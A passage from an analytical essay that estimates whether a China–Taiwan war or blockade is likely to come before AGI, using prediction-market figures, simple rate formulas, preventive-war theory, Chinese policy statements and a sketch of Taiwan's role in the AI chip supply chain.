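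A war's timing is also harder to predict than AGI's because it depends more on one person. If one AI company gets stuck, another will probably reach the same milestone some months later, so surprises at individual companies partly cancel out. But if Xi died or changed his mind, the date of a war could move by a decade. This is a good reason to express the risk of war as an annual rate and to distrust predictions that name a year.

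History gives a rough starting point for that rate, though it gives no comparable one for AGI. China has not attempted a landing on Taiwan's main island in the 77 years since 1949. Laplace's rule of succession, a rule of thumb for events that have not happened yet, divides one by the number of years plus two, which gives about 1.3 per cent a year. This is probably too low for the late 2020s, because the PLA had no realistic means of crossing the strait for most of those 77 years.

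### What publishing a date does

Forecasts of a war can affect whether it happens, because the people who would start it can read them. Beijing can expect a better-prepared opponent in a year that American officials call dangerous, and may expect a less alert one in a year they call safe. A warning can prevent a war, as Admiral Davidson hopes his did, but it could also make one more likely if each side mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack.

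In *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, Liu (2026) argues that the focus on 2027 has distorted global priorities and caused unnecessary panic, and that many observers overstate the likelihood of war. This is fair criticism of people who treat 2027 as an invasion date, but it has less force against someone who puts the chance of war at 5 per cent a year. Even at that probability, a war that could cost tens of trillions of dollars justifies a lot of preparation, which can be done without panic.

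AI forecasts can also influence what they predict. Forecasts of short timelines may attract investment and lead companies to hurry, or they may lead governments to slow development, as Lifland and colleagues want. But unless governments imposed a pause, it would take many investors, engineers and officials to change the date of AGI by much, while a handful of leaders in Beijing can change the date of a war.

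### Early warning

There is fairly good warning before AGI, at least for people with access to evidence inside the AI companies. The AI Futures Project expects an Automated Coder and then a Superhuman AI Researcher to come first, and METR's measurements of task length and research speed should show how close each is. The main problem is that the best evidence is inside the companies, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was very uncertain even though METR had access to that evidence.

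The amount of warning before a war would depend on the operation. An invasion would need hundreds of thousands of troops and a large merchant fleet, which would be very hard to hide from satellites. A blockade would need a much smaller force. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Blockade* reports that the PLA took four days to encircle Taiwan in its 2022 exercises, two days in 2023 and 24 hours in 2024. China could begin a quarantine with a customs announcement.

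China is also trying to act faster once an invasion starts. According to a US official in the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, China is thought to have learned from the wars in Iran and Ukraine that an invasion must move quickly and avoid a long conflict. China would still need to gather ships and troops beforehand, but an exercise could hide some of that.

Observers are already used to the exercises. On 30 December 2025, during Chinese live-fire drills near Taiwan, traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance of a blockade by June 2026 at 10 per cent, according to Benzinga's *Will China Attack Taiwan In 2026?* (2025). The figure had been 17 per cent a month earlier and 24 per cent in October. Ignoring those drills turned out to be correct, but if a real blockade began as a drill, Taiwan and its partners would lose valuable time by ignoring it.

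Better signals would be steps too expensive to repeat for every exercise. China might pull hundreds of merchant ships out of trade, call up reservists, or move its foreign reserves out of reach of sanctions. Even these steps would show only that Beijing was getting ready. Xi could still call off an attack at the last moment, or use the preparations as a bluff.

### What a missed date shows

When the annual rate of war is low, a year without war is only weak evidence of how low it is. Suppose someone thinks the rate is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 3 per cent a year. Three years without war have a probability of 74 per cent at the higher rate and 91 per cent at the lower one. If no war has started by the end of 2029, the probability that the higher rate is right should fall only from 50 per cent to about 45 per cent.

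AI forecasts are easier to test than war forecasts because they make bolder claims about the near future. Suppose someone thinks two forecasters are equally likely to be right. One gives AGI a 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, the top of the AI Futures Project's range, and the other, a sceptic, gives it 5 per cent. If 2028 begins without AGI, that person's confidence in the first forecaster should drop from 50 to 27 per cent. People would also learn from how close AI had come. A model that did most research by itself but still needed supervision would be a near miss, while one that had stopped improving would suggest that the forecaster's whole method was wrong. War forecasts may offer no comparable evidence, because the public might never learn that Beijing came close to attacking.

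This comparison leaves out deliberate slowdowns and wars, either of which would make the miss weaker evidence against the forecaster.

### Current probabilities of invasion and blockade

Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, has the most detailed questions. *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) had 886 forecasters by 18 November 2025. They gave a 10 per cent chance of a full-scale invasion by "2028", which means before 2028 begins, since the entry for 2025 closed on 1 January of that year. *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan before the following years?* (Metaculus, 2023) had only 90 forecasters, who gave a 40 per cent chance of a blockade before 2030 and a 70 per cent chance before 2035.

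In *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, a play-money market on Manifold, users put the chance at 32 per cent on 9 May 2026. Manifold settles this market by the outcome of the Metaculus invasion question, so the two cover the same event.

Polymarket's users bet real money, and its markets have looser definitions. Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*, which tracks one of these markets, showed a 13 per cent chance on 29 July 2026. The market counts any offensive meant to take control of any part of Taiwan's territory, including inhabited outlying islands such as Kinmen, so the chance of an invasion of the main island should be lower than 13 per cent.

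Polymarket's *Will China blockade Taiwan by in 2026?* stood at 7 per cent on 15 June 2026. It counts as a blockade if China uses or threatens force to stop normal foreign commercial traffic at the main island's principal ports or airports for 24 hours, so a strict quarantine could qualify. Polymarket's *China x Taiwan military clash* has the lowest threshold, because it counts any use of force between the two militaries, even an exchange of gunfire. It stood at 11 per cent in May 2026 for the rest of the year.

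These figures cover periods of different lengths, so they are hard to compare directly. An annual rate puts them on the same footing. If p is the probability and t is the number of years left, the constant rate that would produce it is:

annual rate = −ln(1 − p) / t

| Source and date | Event | Probability | Implied annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus (casens), 18 November 2025 | Full-scale invasion before 2028 | 10% | 5% |
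| Manifold, as quoted by Sosis, 1 January 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 22% | 12% |
| Manifold, 9 May 2026 | Full-scale invasion before 2030 | 32% | 11% |
| Polymarket, via Orrery, 29 July 2026 | Offensive to take any inhabited territory Taiwan governs, by the end of 2027 | 13% | 10% |
| Metaculus, 18 November 2025 | Full-scale blockade before 2030 | 40% | 12% |
| Polymarket, 15 June 2026 | Closure of main ports or airports for 24 hours, by the end of 2026 | 7% | 13% |
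| Polymarket, May 2026 | Any use of force between the two militaries, by the end of 2026 | 11% | About 18% |

The two blockade forecasts, 40 and 7 per cent, imply almost the same annual rate, and most of the gap between them comes from their different deadlines. The agreement may be partly luck, because the definitions differ and few people took part in either forecast. The Metaculus blockade figures and the number of forecasters were the same in June and November 2025, which suggests that hardly anyone was updating their forecasts.

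The invasion forecasts disagree more. The Metaculus forecast implies about half the rate that Manifold's do, even though one of the Manifold markets depends on the same question. Some of this gap may be due to the dates, since the Metaculus figure is more than a year old. In July 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 20 per cent chance of an invasion before 2028. The shorter time remaining would have lowered that only to about 17 per cent by November, so most of the fall to 10 per cent came from forecasters changing their minds. Manifold's traders apparently changed theirs less, and play money gives them only a weak reason to correct a price that is too high.

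A related problem is that real-money markets that last a long time give traders little reason to correct small errors in the price. A trader who thinks 13 per cent is too high can pay 87 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if there is no offensive by the end of 2027. If the true chance were 8 per cent, the expected profit would be about 4 per cent a year, ignoring any interest the site pays. Few people would tie up much money for that, so the Polymarket price is weak evidence on whether the chance is 13 per cent or 8.

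In November 2025, 59 Metaculus forecasters gave a 13 per cent chance that China would control at least half of Taiwan before 2030. The chance of an invasion should be higher, because an invasion could fail.

Experts are mostly less worried about the next two years than the traders, though they rarely give numbers. Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?* cites the China analyst Amanda Hsiao, who said on 19 March 2026 that by purging its top officers Beijing had in practice ruled out invading for two years or more. It also cites the Economist Intelligence Unit, which on 5 May called a "direct, purposeful" invasion unlikely and named the prospect of American intervention as the biggest deterrent. That wording does not rule out a crisis that gets out of hand. ICDS also expects no attack in 2027 or 2028.

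Von Sydow (2024), in *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, reviewed forecasts and scenarios from 2013 to 2023 for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs. A significant share of experts thought China would probably use some kind of force against Taiwan within ten years, but forecasters rated the overall risk of war as low. These findings are compatible if many of the experts were thinking of limited force, such as the seizure of an islet, a missile strike or a blockade.

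A 3 to 5 per cent chance of an invasion during 2027 seems more reasonable than the 10 per cent or more that the Manifold and Polymarket prices imply. The US officials' assessment is more recent than all of those prices and uses information that traders don't have. There is less reason to lower the blockade figures, because the purge and the lack of landing ships matter much less to a blockade. Beyond 2028, there is too little evidence to say whether an annual rate of 3 or 10 per cent is more accurate.

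### A worked example

Suppose that war has a constant annual rate w, that AGI has a constant annual rate a, and that neither event affects the other. At any moment before either has happened, war's share of the combined risk is w/(w + a). That share never changes, so it is also the chance that war comes first:

P(war first) = w / (w + a), where a = ln 2 / (median years to AGI)

With a war rate of 0.03 and a median of four years to AGI, a is 0.693 / 4 = 0.173. The chance that war comes first is then 0.03 / 0.203, or about 15 per cent.

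This is the chance of war coming first with no time limit, even if both events are a century away. For a fixed horizon of T years, the formula becomes:

P(war first, within T years) = w / (w + a) × (1 − e^(−(w + a)T))

The table applies both formulas to illustrative inputs over the three years from the start of 2027. Percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| War rate | Median years to AGI | War first, no time limit | War first by end of 2029 | AGI first by end of 2029 | Neither by end of 2029 |
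|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2 | 8% | 5% | 62% | 32% |
| 0.03 | 4 | 15% | 7% | 39% | 54% |
| 0.03 | 20 | 46% | 8% | 9% | 82% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 22% | 17% | 57% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 4 | 37% | 20% | 35% | 44% |
| 0.10 | 20 | 74% | 25% | 9% | 67% |

A median of two years is slightly longer than the AI Futures Project's November forecasts imply, which leaves some room for the slowdowns that the project excludes. A median of twenty years roughly matches that of the superforecasters on the expert panel. With the war rate held at the higher figure, lengthening the median from two years to twenty raises the chance that war comes first from 22 to 74 per cent.

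Over three years, though, the AGI date makes much less difference. At the higher war rate, the chance that war comes first by the end of 2029 is 17 per cent with the shortest AGI timeline and 25 per cent with the longest. A planner who only cares about the next three years can therefore learn more from studying China than from settling the argument about when AGI will arrive. With a long timeline, the most likely result for the decade is neither war nor AGI.

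The formula also shows how much the newer AI dates weaken Sosis's case. In January 2026, Manifold's 37 per cent chance of an invasion before 2030 implied an annual rate of about 0.115, and the superintelligence date that Sosis used was about eight years away. With those figures, the chance of an invasion coming first was 57 per cent. With a median of two years to AGI and an annual war rate of 0.10, it is 22 per cent. Part of this fall comes from changing the milestone from superintelligence to AGI, which comes earlier, but most of it comes from the shorter timeline.

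The chance that war comes first is higher if blockades count as war. Both blockade forecasts imply a rate of about 0.13 a year, which gives a 27 per cent chance that a blockade comes before AGI if the median for AGI is two years away, 43 per cent if it is four years and 79 per cent if it is 20. Adding the invasion rate would count some wars twice, so the combined rate is somewhere between the larger of the two rates and their sum.

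### Where the formula fails

Neither event has a constant rate. For AGI, a constant rate with a two-year median implies a 29 per cent chance that it arrives in the first year, and makes the first month the most likely one. Most forecasters think AGI becomes more likely as AI takes over more of the research. At the other extreme, AGI might arrive exactly on its median date. With a war rate of 0.10 a year, the chance that war comes first would then be 18, 33 or 86 per cent for AGI medians of two, four or 20 years, instead of 22, 37 or 74 per cent. The constant-rate formula slightly overstates the chance that war comes first when the AGI date is near, and understates it when the date is far away.

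If the risk of war rises after 2028, assuming a constant risk causes a bigger error for people who expect AGI soon. Suppose the annual rate is only 0.02 in 2027 and 2028, while Beijing waits for the elections in Taiwan and the United States, and 0.10 from 2029 on. The chance that war comes first is then 14 per cent with a median AGI timeline of two years, 28 per cent with four years and 70 per cent with 20. Using 0.10 throughout would overstate the chance by more than half for the two-year timeline, but only slightly for the 20-year one. If AGI is close, the danger in the next two years matters most, so a rate averaged over a decade is the wrong input.

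Forecasters disagree about whether the risk will rise. The July 2025 Metaculus figures were 20 per cent before 2028, 30 per cent before 2030 and 41 per cent before 2035. They imply an annual rate of about 7 per cent in 2028 and 2029, falling to about 3 per cent in the early 2030s. Those forecasters apparently thought that China would either act in the late 2020s or lose interest or opportunity. The US officials who later spoke to Reuters expect the danger to grow from 2028 if Taiwan's ruling party wins re-election.

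The formula also assumes that the events are independent, but a war would probably delay AGI by cutting off chips. A very small play-money market on Manifold, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, gave only an 18 per cent chance in December 2025 that military research spending would outweigh the damage to the chip industry. The delay wouldn't change which event came first, because the war would already have started, but it does affect which AGI forecast to use. The right forecast is for the date of AGI if there is no war, with any other slowdowns included. The AI Futures Project's dates leave out the other slowdowns as well as war, so they are too early for this purpose. The panel's dates may already include the effect of a war, so using them could count it twice.

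The comparison is harder if the AI race changes the risk of war. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, a fast one with a median of two years to AGI and a slow one with a median of 20. If the war rate is 0.05 a year in both, the overall chance that war comes first is 36 per cent. If the race raises the rate to 0.09 in the fast world only, that chance rises only to 40 per cent, because AGI usually arrives before the higher rate has had much effect. If the rate is 0.09 in the fast world but 0.01 in the slow one, the average is still 0.05, but the chance that war comes first falls to about 22 per cent, because most of the risk is now in the world with less time for a war to start before AGI.

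## How the AI race could bring a war forward or hold it back

AI could affect whether and when China attacks Taiwan. Most of the worry is about preventive war, in which Beijing would attack early because it expected to be weaker later. But AI also gives China reasons to wait, and its leaders have so far shown few signs of the beliefs that would lead them to fight over AI.

### Why a state might fight early

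War is so destructive that two states should nearly always be able to find a settlement both prefer to fighting. In the 1990s the political scientist James Fearon explained why they sometimes can't. One reason he gave is that a state growing stronger can't guarantee that it will keep today's promises once it has the power to break them.

If the United States were about to build AI that gave it overwhelming military superiority, an American president could promise not to use it to settle Taiwan's status for good, but nothing would bind the next president to that promise. Beijing might then prefer a war at today's odds to a peace whose terms Washington could later change. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an online essay, applies Fearon's account of war to rapid AI progress. It adds that national pride could make leaders refuse to give up any autonomy, even where coordination required it.

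Karl Mueller of RAND cites Japan in 1941 as a state that launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might plausibly feel the same desperation. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

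Some made-up numbers show how much this logic demands. Rate China's long-run position on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose peace is worth 40 to Beijing if AI changes little, but only 5 if the United States gains a decisive lead in AI. A war now would leave China at 50 on average, minus 30 for the cost of fighting, so war is worth 20. If r is the probability that Beijing gives to a decisive American lead, then:

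value of waiting = 40 − 35r

War is a better choice for China than waiting only if r is above 57 per cent, and even that assumes the war would certainly prevent the American lead. If the war might fail to prevent it, China could suffer the losses of a war and still lose the race. A leader who was certain that the lead was coming would then attack only if the war had a better than two-in-three chance of preventing it.

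AI matters more if Beijing is already close to fighting for other reasons. If politics raised the value of war from 20 to 35, and the war were certain to work, a 15 per cent chance of a decisive American lead would be enough for Beijing to choose war.

### From silicon shield to target

For AI to give Beijing a strong reason to attack Taiwan's chip supply, its leaders would have to believe that:

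- AGI is near
- AGI would give whoever gets it first a decisive advantage
- China is losing the race
- cutting off Taiwan's chips would change the result

If they gave the first of the four beliefs a 70 per cent chance of being true, and each later belief a 70 per cent chance if the earlier ones were true, they would put the chance of all four being true at only 24 per cent.

The fullest argument that Beijing might come to believe all four is in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, Lawfare, August 2025). The article starts from the "silicon shield", the idea that the world's need for Taiwanese chips protects the island from attack. China had a reason not to disrupt a supply that it used itself, but American export controls have increasingly cut it off from Taiwan's most advanced chips. It now has less to lose from a disruption, while the United States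 has more to lose than before because it still depends on those chips for its lead in AI.

An attack on Taiwan would do less damage to American AI once the United States no longer depended heavily on the island's chip industry, so if China wanted to do that damage, it would have to act before then. TSMC began making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in early 2025 and has committed over $100 billion to expanding there. But chips from Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished product. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

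Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that AI could add to the motives Beijing already has for a war. But they write that political considerations will "undoubtedly be the most important" for Beijing, and they list reasons for Xi to hold back, including a fragile economy and doubts about the PLA. Their argument is much easier to defend than the idea that China would invade only to win a technology race.

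The shield is probably stronger than the article's title suggests. The controls apply to the most advanced chips, and a war would still cut Chinese manufacturers off from the many ordinary chips they buy from Taiwan. Washington has also loosened the controls at times. Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China’s threats toward Taiwan* notes that in July 2025 the White House let Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip useful for AI. Each such sale gives China a little more to lose from a war, although it also helps China catch up.

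The effect of the Arizona chip plants on deterrence is harder to judge. They reduce what China would gain by cutting off Taiwan's chips, but they also make the United States less dependent on the island, which might make an American president less willing to fight for it.

An invasion meant to stop American AI makes the most sense if Beijing expects AGI around the early 2030s. US officials think an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, so if AGI arrives in 2027, an invasion would probably come too late to stop it. If AGI arrives in the 2040s, chip factories elsewhere will probably have made Taiwan less important by then. Timing limits a blockade less, because the Pentagon judges that China could already impose one.

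### Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described "an eerie convergence" between AGI timelines and "Taiwan invasion timelines" in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The chapter gives 2027 for both, with a question mark each time, and compares Taiwan to Berlin in 1960 if most of the world's uranium had been there. Aschenbrenner saw "a real chance" that the last stage of the race to AGI would take place during a world war.

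Aschenbrenner calls 2027 an invasion timeline, but he describes it as the year when China might be "ready to invade", which is a claim about capability and not about when an invasion would happen. The date's convergence with AGI timelines is also mostly a coincidence, because it comes from the PLA's centenary and not from any forecast about AI.

The uranium comparison is better because it explains why Taiwan would matter more to leaders who took AGI seriously. But the chapter doesn't explain why China would attack Taiwan in particular. Aschenbrenner describes the incentive for a first strike in a footnote, but the targets there are the enemy's computing clusters, which each side would want to disable before the other gained an irreversible lead.

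Other parts of the chapter make a Chinese attack look less necessary. Aschenbrenner argues that China can compete by making its own 7-nanometre chips, building power plants faster than the United States does, and stealing American algorithms. If Beijing agreed, it would not think it was losing the AI race.

Aschenbrenner also proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China a deal, with guarantees that it will not interfere in China's affairs. This proposal faces Fearon's problem, because the United States would make the offer just when a preventive war looked most tempting to China, and would soon be strong enough to break its promise.

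*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, also involves Taiwan. In it, China has far less compute than the United States and steals an American AI model. The United States responds with cyberattacks, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. Chinese leaders discuss a blockade or an invasion to remove America's advantage in chips, but the scenario's two endings include neither. The episode can help readers work through how leaders might reason if they held all four beliefs, but it isn't evidence that they do, because the events are invented.

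### Do China's leaders think AGI is near?

Some official Chinese documents treat AGI as a goal. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* traces local AGI initiatives to 2020 and argues that Beijing wants both AGI and the rapid spread of AI through the economy. It also quotes Xi urging the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes an instruction to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", as quoted in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*.

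The plan falls short of a crash programme to build AGI, which it mentions in the same passage as robots, swarms and models for particular industries. In January 2026 Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" but grouped it with quantum computing and biotechnology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech*. Someone who expected AI to match human experts within a few years would probably not see the three technologies as comparable.

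Western analysts disagree about how seriously China takes AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) called the US–China race to AGI a powerful but misleading narrative and argued that Beijing puts long-term development first. After Chinese companies released strong new models in the summer of 2026, a second article in The Wire China said it was a misconception that Beijing's focus on deployment means China isn't "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously. Both articles have a point, since a government can want AGI eventually and still put most of its effort into using AI in factories and hospitals. But leaders would start a preventive war over AGI only if they thought it was close, and an interest in AGI doesn't show that they do.

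On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's (2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. Some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", and some people may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

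The essay undermines the claim that nobody near the Party's leadership takes very powerful AI seriously, but it gives no date for AGI and does not say that the first country to build it will dominate the others. Its recommendations are mild. Qing Yuan criticises unilateral export controls, wants to keep room for innovation, and suggests that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. An earlier commentary on the journal's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* by Zhong Yan (2026) ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), also treated loss of control as a real risk but insisted that stopping the development or use of AI was not the answer.

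Xi himself now sounds more worried too. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) described a shift in his language in July from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Later that month, at a conference in Shanghai, he made his first known reference to a loss of control over AI specifically. An expert writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* cautioned that it was still unclear whether China's leaders worry about AI pursuing goals of its own. Catherine Thorbecke argued in a September opinion column for The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), that Beijing's more immediate fear is of people using AI to tear society apart.

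Fear of losing control of AI could make war more or less likely. A Chinese leader with that fear would have a reason to stop an American project that seemed reckless, whichever country was ahead. The same leader would also have a reason to cooperate with Washington, and so far Beijing has chosen talks. In November Trump said that the two presidents had agreed to do "joint guardrails", though China's account of the meeting gave little detail.

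A government's actions are better evidence of its beliefs than what its journals publish. *AI 2027* predicted that China would mobilise by mid-2026, but this had not happened when the AI Futures Project checked in August, and the predicted merger of the country's leading AI companies would be difficult to hide. If China's leaders believe that AGI is near, they probably don't yet believe it strongly enough to reorganise the country around it, let alone to start a war.

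This could change quickly. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before became public only this autumn, and Chinese officials can read it too. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI quoted by ChinaTalk, was glad in December 2025 that China did not seem to take the prospect of AGI very seriously, because a country that realizes its importance late has a harder time catching up and might do something dangerous.

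### Do they think it would be decisive, and that China is losing?

People in China disagree about how much AI will change. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises an article by the scholar Jiang Yuhao, who argues that huge spending on AI has so far raised productivity mainly in the technology sector. Jiang also thinks today's models can only do explicit and highly repetitive tasks, which is hard to reconcile with their recent proofs of famous mathematical conjectures. People inside China's AI companies are more ambitious. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", though the companies seem convinced about AGI but not about superintelligence.

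The case for preventive war is much weaker if AGI is merely very useful. Aschenbrenner's version of that case depends on AI that could find hidden submarines and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they were launched. Fearon replies, in a paper for the RAND and Perry World House collection, that such AI is unlikely. A disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right the first time, with no realistic way to test them. The target could use decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or hide weapons in the attacker's own cities.

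If Fearon is right, China could lose the race to AGI and still be safe from conquest, which removes the most desperate reason for a preventive war. Beijing would still worry about Taiwan, because China's nuclear weapons protect the mainland far more reliably than they protect its chance of taking the island. Fearon accepts that AI could still help a country take or defend territory that matters less to its rival. Chinese leaders might therefore fear that American AI would put Taiwan out of reach for good, and they could attack early even if they didn't care about chips. The first two beliefs would still matter, but AGI would only have to be decisive around Taiwan.

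The idea that China is losing has mixed support. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), writes that the gap with the United States keeps narrowing. Zhou points to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came fourth overall in an independent comparison of 189 models, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Zhou adds that many in the industry now think electricity limits the growth of AI more than chips do. That should encourage Beijing, because Aschenbrenner estimates that in the decade before 2024 China built about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

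However, Zhou's comparison covers released models, and American companies have stronger ones that they use internally. Chips also still hold Chinese companies back. According to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, the chief executive of Huawei Cloud admitted in 2024 that China had limited computing power, and DeepSeek delayed a model for lack of compute. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that compute was still a real constraint for Chinese developers, but that they had real workarounds.

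A Chinese leader who reads all this could reasonably conclude that China is a few months behind and has a fair chance of catching up. That position isn't desperate enough to lead to a preventive war. But the gap might start to look permanent if American companies used AI to speed up their own research and China could not do the same. Public essays are weak evidence of what Xi believes, because a Chinese author would have trouble publishing the view that the country was losing.

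### What an attack on Taiwan would achieve

China might attack Taiwan to deny its chips to the United States or to take the factories for itself. Samuel Hammond, an economist who testified to Congress in September 2025, said that a Chinese takeover would cause a "global depression" because Beijing would cut off the supply of chips. Defense One suggested that China's leaders might accept a depression in exchange for a lasting advantage in AI. This seems doubtful if the advantage depends on capturing working factories, since a war would probably damage them and leave them without their foreign suppliers.

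Denial is more realistic, but China would also lose the Taiwanese chips it relies on. That doesn't rule out an attack, because in a race only the relative loss matters. In an earlier commentary, Mueller and two RAND colleagues noted that a losing state might gladly accept a loss if its opponent lost more. The size of China's loss would depend on how much of the missing supply Chinese factories could replace.

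An attack might also fail to stop American progress. American companies would still have the chips already in their data centres, and they could keep improving their algorithms, which Aschenbrenner credits with at least half of AI progress. The attack could even backfire if the US government responded by putting AI on a wartime footing and giving the leading companies whatever they needed.

If China only wanted to delay American AI, invading Taiwan would be one of the most expensive and conspicuous ways to do it. China has other options, and has already restricted exports of rare earth metals and magnets in response to American controls. Mueller lists cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers among the possible forms of preventive attack. A state could hope to deny some of these, but not an invasion.

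China might not want to delay AGI. Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy, in which China lets the Americans reach AGI first, steals what it can, and expects to be better at putting the technology to use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. If China followed this strategy, an attack on the chip supply would destroy the research it hoped to copy. Beijing's emphasis on applications is consistent with the strategy, but its leaders would probably have much the same emphasis if they didn't expect AGI soon.

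The AI race probably adds little to the 3 to 5 per cent chance of an invasion in 2027. It could add more from 2028, when the PLA may be better prepared and Beijing will have seen another year of AI progress.

### How AI could delay a war

The PLA may expect AI to solve some of its problems, such as coordinating a landing on many beaches at once. Fearon thinks that AI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, if China got it first. A commander who expected to have such tools in 2030 would have a good reason not to attack in 2028.

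Fearon guesses that once several countries have AGI, it will favour the defender, because attackers have to cross open ground while sensors and weapons get better at finding them. A fleet crossing a strait would be at least as exposed. AI could also make it easier for each side to hack the other's computer networks, so neither could be sure that its own systems would work in a war. Fearon says this could be "a mild force for peace".

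If Chinese leaders expect AI to make Taiwan much harder to take in five years, they have a reason to attack before then. American officials who advertise how strong their AI weapons will be may therefore increase the danger in the short run, particularly if the PLA thinks it could win today. A sudden or secret improvement in Taiwan's defenses gives Chinese leaders no chance to attack first, but it can't deter them until they learn about it.

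American talk about AGI creates a similar risk. Katzke (2025) points out that the usual argument for racing to superintelligence assumes that it would be militarily decisive and that states put survival first. On those assumptions, a rival would have strong reason to fight before it lost the race, so racing could cause a war. Katzke calls this a trust dilemma, in which both countries would prefer mutual restraint but race because neither trusts the other to hold back. If so, reliable evidence of restraint could reduce the danger. A prisoner's dilemma would be worse because each country would want to race whatever the other did.

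### RAND and Perry World House on preventive attack

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House collection, expects fast AI progress to make relations steadier if rivals can observe it. She argues that the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which governments don't know what their rivals can do and assume the worst. Fast, visible progress would shorten that period, and AGI could then help leaders simulate a crisis and see how the other side might interpret a blockade or sanctions.

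The argument depends on a moderate level of transparency, enough for governments to follow each other's test results and computing power. The heavy redactions in METR's report on Anthropic suggest that this condition doesn't hold today. Kreps also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. More importantly, transparency prevents wars that start from a misjudgement, but a preventive war can start without one. If China could see clearly that it was about to fall permanently behind, transparency would make war more likely.

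In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, takes nearly the opposite view of speed. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He argues that companies and countries in an AI race will cut corners on safety, and that a state that thinks its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent may feel it has to strike first. Fearon's objections to a disarming strike would offer little reassurance if leaders had not heard or did not believe them. Mueller makes the general argument that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do.

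RAND has also tried to compare the possible wars. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that push states towards preventive war and applied them to AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that an attack is more likely when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent one. This makes sense, because a country that already has AGI knows the technology is real and may have new weapons to protect its lead, while a country that is behind would have to act on a forecast that could be wrong.

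The United States is more likely than China to get AGI first, so on this analysis it is also the more likely attacker. It would presumably target Chinese data centres and chip factories, and the fighting could easily spread to Taiwan. But that war would start after AGI had arrived, so it wouldn't raise the chance of a war over Taiwan before AGI.

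## What a war would do to AI development

A war over Taiwan before AGI would almost certainly delay AGI, because most new AI chips pass through the island. The delay would probably be shorter than the interruption in chip supply, because existing chips and better software would allow some progress to continue.

### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are the largest designers of AI chips. TSMC makes the processors for these chips, called logic dies, on silicon wafers. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips is CoWoS. Other manufacturers build the finished chips into servers for data centres.

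| Step | Who does it | Dependence on Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Mostly American companies | Low |
| Fabrication | Almost entirely TSMC | Very high, though Arizona now makes some |
| Memory | Mainly South Korean companies and Micron | Limited, though Micron has plants there |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Very high |
| Servers | Mostly Taiwanese companies, with factories in several countries | Moderate |

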